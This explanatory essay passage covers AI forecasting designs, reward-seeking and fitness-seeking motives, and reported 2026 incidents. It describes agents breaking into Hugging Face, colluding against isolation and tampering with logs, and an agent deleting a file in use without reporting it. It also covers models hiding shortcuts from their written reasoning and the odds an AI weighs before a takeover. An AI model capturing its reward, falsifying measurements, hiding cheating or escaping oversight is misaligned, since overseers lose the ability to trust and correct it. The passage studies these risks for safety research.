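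Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine learning terms. A hidden answer is a training case, and the outcome is the correct label. People may see the question while they produce the label, but the AI's answer must not influence them. The AI keeps learning as conditions change, though it may perform poorly while it adjusts.

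Hiding one AI's answer doesn't stop forecasts from affecting the outcome if people can read another AI's answer. Suppose many hospitals use such AIs to forecast whether a software supplier will go bankrupt, and cancel their contracts if bankruptcy looks likely. When one hospital hides its forecast, the others still act on theirs, so its AI learns to predict the cancellations those forecasts cause. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against asking a second AI the same question after hiding the first one's answer.

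A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be what people need. In the intensive care unit, a counterfactual oracle would put the patients' risk at 90%, because they get no extra care when nobody reads the forecast. The doctors do read it and give extra care, which makes the forecast false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that warnings about future risks should be self-defeating in this way. The human in the counterfactual loop can also use a forecast that assumes no readers, since it needs only the answer that the director would give unaided.

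The director, however, wants to know how replacing the system would go if the hospital followed the AI's advice, and in the hidden cases nobody has that advice. Suppose 10,000 hospitals ask and a machine hides 1% of the answers. If 20 of those 100 directors replace their systems anyway, developers get only 20 results for replacement. Those directors were keen enough to go ahead without advice, so their results may be a poor guide to the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The hospitals could likewise agree to replace some systems when the answer is hidden, but they would again be making major decisions at random.

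For some questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke would let people read every answer but restrict the AI to a short list of harmless ones, such as company names. This limits what the AI can tell its readers, but a forecast can still cause the outcome it predicts. They consider the method least suitable when naming an unlikely option makes it likely.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants a forecaster that stays honest even when people read its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it on a fixed collection of statements to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining those statements with a set of starting assumptions. Developers must not reward or select a version of the predictor because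 of what happened when people used its forecasts, so they cannot choose the saved version that did best after release. These results can still go into the data for a later predictor, as ordinary observations.

The data separate facts from claims. A measured count of allergy records appears as a fact, while a supplier's assurance appears as "the supplier said in March that every record had transferred". To explain why the supplier said this, the predictor must also estimate whether every record had transferred. Developers can then ask the predictor about the records themselves, whereas an AI trained to forecast the director's judgement would predict only what the director will conclude.

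Given a forecast we might publish, such as 75%, the predictor estimates what the chance of success would be if we published it. Separate code, which people can inspect, selects a forecast that matches the predictor's estimate. In the first hospital that is 75%. For the bank it could be 10%, 60% or 90%, and the code selects one by a written rule, such as taking the safest.

In the intensive care unit, no published number would match the risk that results from publishing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could then publish the closest one, but that is 70%, which leaves the patients without extra care. Their safety check might not block this, because it compares the harm from publishing a forecast with the harm from publishing nothing, and publishing nothing would also leave the patients without extra care. The unit should ask for the risk with extra care and the risk without it,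 since a predictor with no stake in the choice has no incentive to misstate either.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define one as a predictor that would make a specified harm too likely even with the safety check in place. Their main theorem says that

$$\text{chance of a dangerous predictor}\le C\times R.$$

If we group all the predictors that training could start from by how well they meet the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

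Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many false answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, only one predictor in $10^{20}$ would make them all. They expect $C$ to be modest because nothing in training rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts. The argument holds only if both numbers are small, and neither has been measured.

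The argument that $R$ is small doesn't cover harm from a single answer, and one false forecast might start a bank run. $C$ could be large if dangerous predictors happened to share some quality that training rewards, such as general capability. The formal condition on training is hard to test from outside and rules out only some kinds of steering. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecasts influence the direction. A predictor that meets the condition can't drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5, but it could still hold the number at zero.

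Other premises concern the data. Nobody may choose the statements or starting assumptions to produce forecasts with a particular effect. The predictor must also interpret "Every record has transferred" as meaning that every record has transferred, not that people would say so. Bengio and colleagues think that training on many related facts and claims will fix the meaning, but they present this as an assumption to test. They acknowledge that the predictor might still hold beliefs it can't put into words, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved. An honest predictor can also be wrong if the data contain too little about a danger.

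The proposal doesn't yet include a finished method for sorting text into facts and claims. The predictor would also have to train on the sorted data from the start, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining an existing model on such data could still give early evidence of whether the approach makes forecasts safer and more accurate.

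## Does the grounding hold if the AI pursues the reward itself?

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor with no stake in the effects of its forecasts. An AI that learns from rewards may develop a stake in the rewards themselves, even if the hospital's director judges all its work correctly. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of the AI's reason for it.

Suppose three AIs each transfer old patient records to the new system. One wants the records to be right, one wants the director's approval, and one wants the highest possible number in the file that the training program reads. As long as the director sees everything and judges well, all three do the same careful work and get the same reward, but in other situations they would behave differently from one another.

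| Situation | Wants correct records | Wants approval | Wants the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director checks everything | Transfers them correctly | Transfers them correctly | Transfers them correctly |
| The director can't see that some allergies are missing | Reports it | Hides it | Hides it |
| The AI could secretly change its stored score | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Changes it |
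| Nobody will see or score the work | Transfers them correctly | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |

An AI can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is faultless. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

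Developers can correct that agent by moving the coin. Moving it wouldn't correct an AI that pursues the reward itself, because the AI would still get the reward by collecting the coin. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states more generally that nobody can reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. If the AI correctly sees a conflict between what developers want and what they reward, training teaches it to choose the reward.

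### Aims close to the reward

Besides pursuing the reward, an AI could acquire other aims of this kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, calls an AI a *fitness-seeker* if it wants to do well by the standards by which training or developers select AIs. A reward-seeker is a fitness-seeker that wants a high reward for the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. If developers reward the AI separately for checking its own work, the check is a new episode, and a reward-seeker has no reason to cover up the mistakes it finds.

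A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. If the hospital's AI is this kind of seeker and gets a single reward in December that counts equally for everything it did, it behaves exactly like a reward-seeker. Under MONA, where an action in March is reinforced only by March's rewards, it would have no reason in March to raise the December score. Redwood Research thinks such an AI might be safer, because one action is rarely enough to seize control.

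An *influence-seeker* is an AI whose goal is to be the one developers end up using. It will give up reward if a suspiciously high score would get it replaced.

Redwood Research finds fitness-seeking aims plausible because they are simple and training can reinforce them on every task. A *schemer* also tries to do well in training, but only to serve a long-term goal of its own. The reasoning that connects good scores to that goal never improves the scores, so training might gradually remove it and leave an AI that aims only to do well. Training won't necessarily produce fitness-seekers, and real AIs would probably have mixed motives.

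Reward-seekers have little loyalty to one another, so if the hospital rewards one copy of the AI for finding faults in another's work, that copy will report them. This stops working once the faults are too subtle for people to recognise, because the checking copy no longer expects a reward for reporting them.

Developers may also be able to expose a reward-seeker with an *honest test*. They give the AI full control of its own training inside a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker cares only about the current reward, so it should do this even if it knows that developers will then discard it, while an influence-seeker would decline.

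Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 training runs produce 60 AIs that want to do good work, 30 reward-seekers and 10 influence-seekers. An honest test exposes 27 of the reward-seekers and none of the influence-seekers. Discarding those 27 cuts the share of AIs with bad aims from 40% to 18%, but influence-seekers then make up 10 of the 13 that remain, up from 10 of 40. Training the AIs on the test could be worse, because a reward-seeker might learn not to believe the test's offer.

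### Taking over the reward or falsifying what it measures

An AI that wants the reward can get it dishonestly in two ways. It can take control of calculating or issuing the reward, which Redwood Research calls *reward signal capture*, or it can falsify the measurements that people use to calculate the reward, which Redwood calls *measurement tampering*.

| What grounds the reward | Capture | Tampering |
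|---|---|---|
| The director's rating | The AI changes the director's 4 to a 10 | The AI leaves failed tests out of its report, and the director sincerely gives it a 10 |
| The outcome in December | The AI changes the stored result from "no" to "yes" | The AI logs in from every ward, so that every ward seems to be using the system |
| The director's later decision | Somebody else controls the reward by December and ignores the decision | The director decides after reading a false count of transferred allergy records |

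Capture leaves the director's judgement intact but stops it from affecting the reward. Debate, amplification or a more careful committee would improve the judgement, but it still wouldn't affect the reward. The director could detect a changed score by keeping a separate copy of the ratings, provided the AI couldn't access it.

After tampering, the reward still follows the judgement, so the two copies of the ratings match. To find the tampering, the director needs evidence that didn't pass through the AI, such as the staff's own check of a sample of records. An AI that wants approval has a motive to tamper but not to capture the reward, because changing a stored number doesn't please anyone.

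Waiting until December for an outcome or a decision gives the AI eleven months for both, including time to reach the computer that stores the score. If the AI makes forecasts, the limit on recursive forecasting applies too, because the AI's best answer depends on who it expects to control the reward by December.

A reward-seeker won't always find it worth the risk to try to take over the reward process. Suppose honest work earns it 0.95 on average, while a takeover attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 95%. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that people can satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources, which makes them safer than schemers. But more capable AIs are more likely to succeed at a takeover, and at some point taking the reward by force may be more reliable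 than earning it.

### Signs of reward-seeking in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheating and tried to tamper with logs.

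Their interest in the scorer is consistent with reward-seeking but doesn't show that they wanted reward for its own sake. An AI with another goal might also study the scorer if it had learned that good scores were useful.

Cheating is also common in ordinary work, though its frequency varies widely. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

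| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

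The low rates at the top of the table show that cheating this often isn't inevitable, but they don't show why those models cheat less. Højmark and colleagues point out that an aligned AI and a reward-seeker can look identical while a grader is watching. Asking the AI may not help either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

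Developers can look for the motive in what a model writes while it reasons, but training can make that evidence unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

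Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking without relying on what the model said about itself. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs. One copy learned that its grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used its grader's preferred style 70% of the time and the second used that same style 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 points.

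This gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when the model had to choose between two authorities and neither was the grader. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a simpler example they give of the behaviour, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

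These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the grader, but not whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Apollo Research thinks current models mostly value it for its own sake, which is the less worrying possibility.

### Tying the reward to human oversight

If developers can't prevent reward-seeking, they might at least influence what the AI counts as a reward. Suppose the hospital's AI cared only about rewards that came from people who were still in charge. It would gain nothing by writing itself a 10, and a supplier's AI couldn't bribe it by promising a higher score.

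Bribery matters because if the hospital can satisfy an AI with few resources, so can others. Redwood Research suggests that an adversary might not have to contact the AI. Whoever ends up in power could use almost no resources to reward the AIs that had helped them, and an AI that expected this might help in advance.

Tying the reward to human oversight would remove much of the motive for capture, and Redwood Research considers it especially useful for that reason. It wouldn't prevent tampering, because a director who believes a false report still gives a genuine reward. Redwood also warns that developers may find it hard to shape the AI's aim so precisely.

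In normal training, the score the director gave and the score the training program used are the same number, which makes it hard to train an AI to pursue one rather than the other. Developers could stage a break-in that puts a false score of 10 in the file, and reward the AI for ignoring it. But a reward-seeker that recognized the exercise would also ignore the false score, because the developers' score was the one that counted. The two aims lead to different behavior only when people have really lost control of the reward, and by then they can't use it to correct the AI.

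Redwood Research proposes training several copies of an AI in situations that look the same, each with rewards designed by different people. Developers would release only the copy trained on their own rewards. The copies can't tell from the situation whose rewards apply, so the released copy should have learned to act on the developers' incentives by default. Training never includes a takeover by an adversary, so whether the copy would still act on those incentives after one depends on how it generalizes.

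Developers could also read the AI's reasoning and reject any answer that took an outsider's incentives into account. Google's experience is a reason to be careful about training against such reasoning, because the AI might learn to leave it out.

Another proposal is to give the AI most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. In the earlier calculation, if its reward for honest behaviour rose from 0.95 to 0.99, the AI would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99%. But an AI that gets a high score for almost anything has little reason to work hard for it, so the method relies on other motives, such as a wish to help the director, to make it do so. The method also still fails once a takeover is nearly certain to succeed.

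### How far can better graders go?

A better grader brings the reward closer to what the director wants. It could change a reward-seeker's behaviour quickly, because the AI only needs to learn what now earns a reward. Redwood Research thinks a few examples might be enough, or even an accurate description of the new grading if developers have a record of telling the AI the truth.

The AI would still do well only in ways that somebody might check. Redwood Research calls the result *Potemkin work*, after the villages that were supposedly only showy fronts. It worries most about AI safety research, which is harder to check than research that makes AI more capable, where an experiment can show whether a score went up.

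In a November 2026 interview, Christiano expected fixing reward hacks and improving graders to help for the next few generations of models (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hoped AIs would work out a solution while they were rapidly improving AI. People would then depend on AIs for safety research, the kind of work where Redwood Research expects a fitness-seeker to be least reliable.

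Christiano also told an audience in Toronto the same month that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026).

Redwood Research is more hopeful about avoiding fitness-seekers altogether, which it says "looks moderately tractable". One method is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the AI during training that it may cheat. An AI that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so the reward doesn't teach it to disregard what people want. Developers could also add a smaller amount of training without that permission, using their best graders, and could teach the AI about the intended motives before it receives any rewards. Redwood Research finds it plausible that carefully combining these methods would eliminate fitness-seeking.

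Apollo Research's list includes the prediction that inoculation prompting would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it. Redwood Research itself warns that the method might produce schemers, because it teaches an AI to do whatever is rewarded in training while leaving its other motives intact. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about later ones.

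Redwood Research and Christiano disagree less than their odds suggest, because they address different questions. Redwood Research asks whether a combination of methods can keep one family of bad motives out of an AI, while Christiano asks whether any single method can control a superintelligence. Redwood Research also expects that sufficiently superintelligent fitness-seekers would probably escape human control, so its optimism depends on preventing these motives before AIs become that capable.
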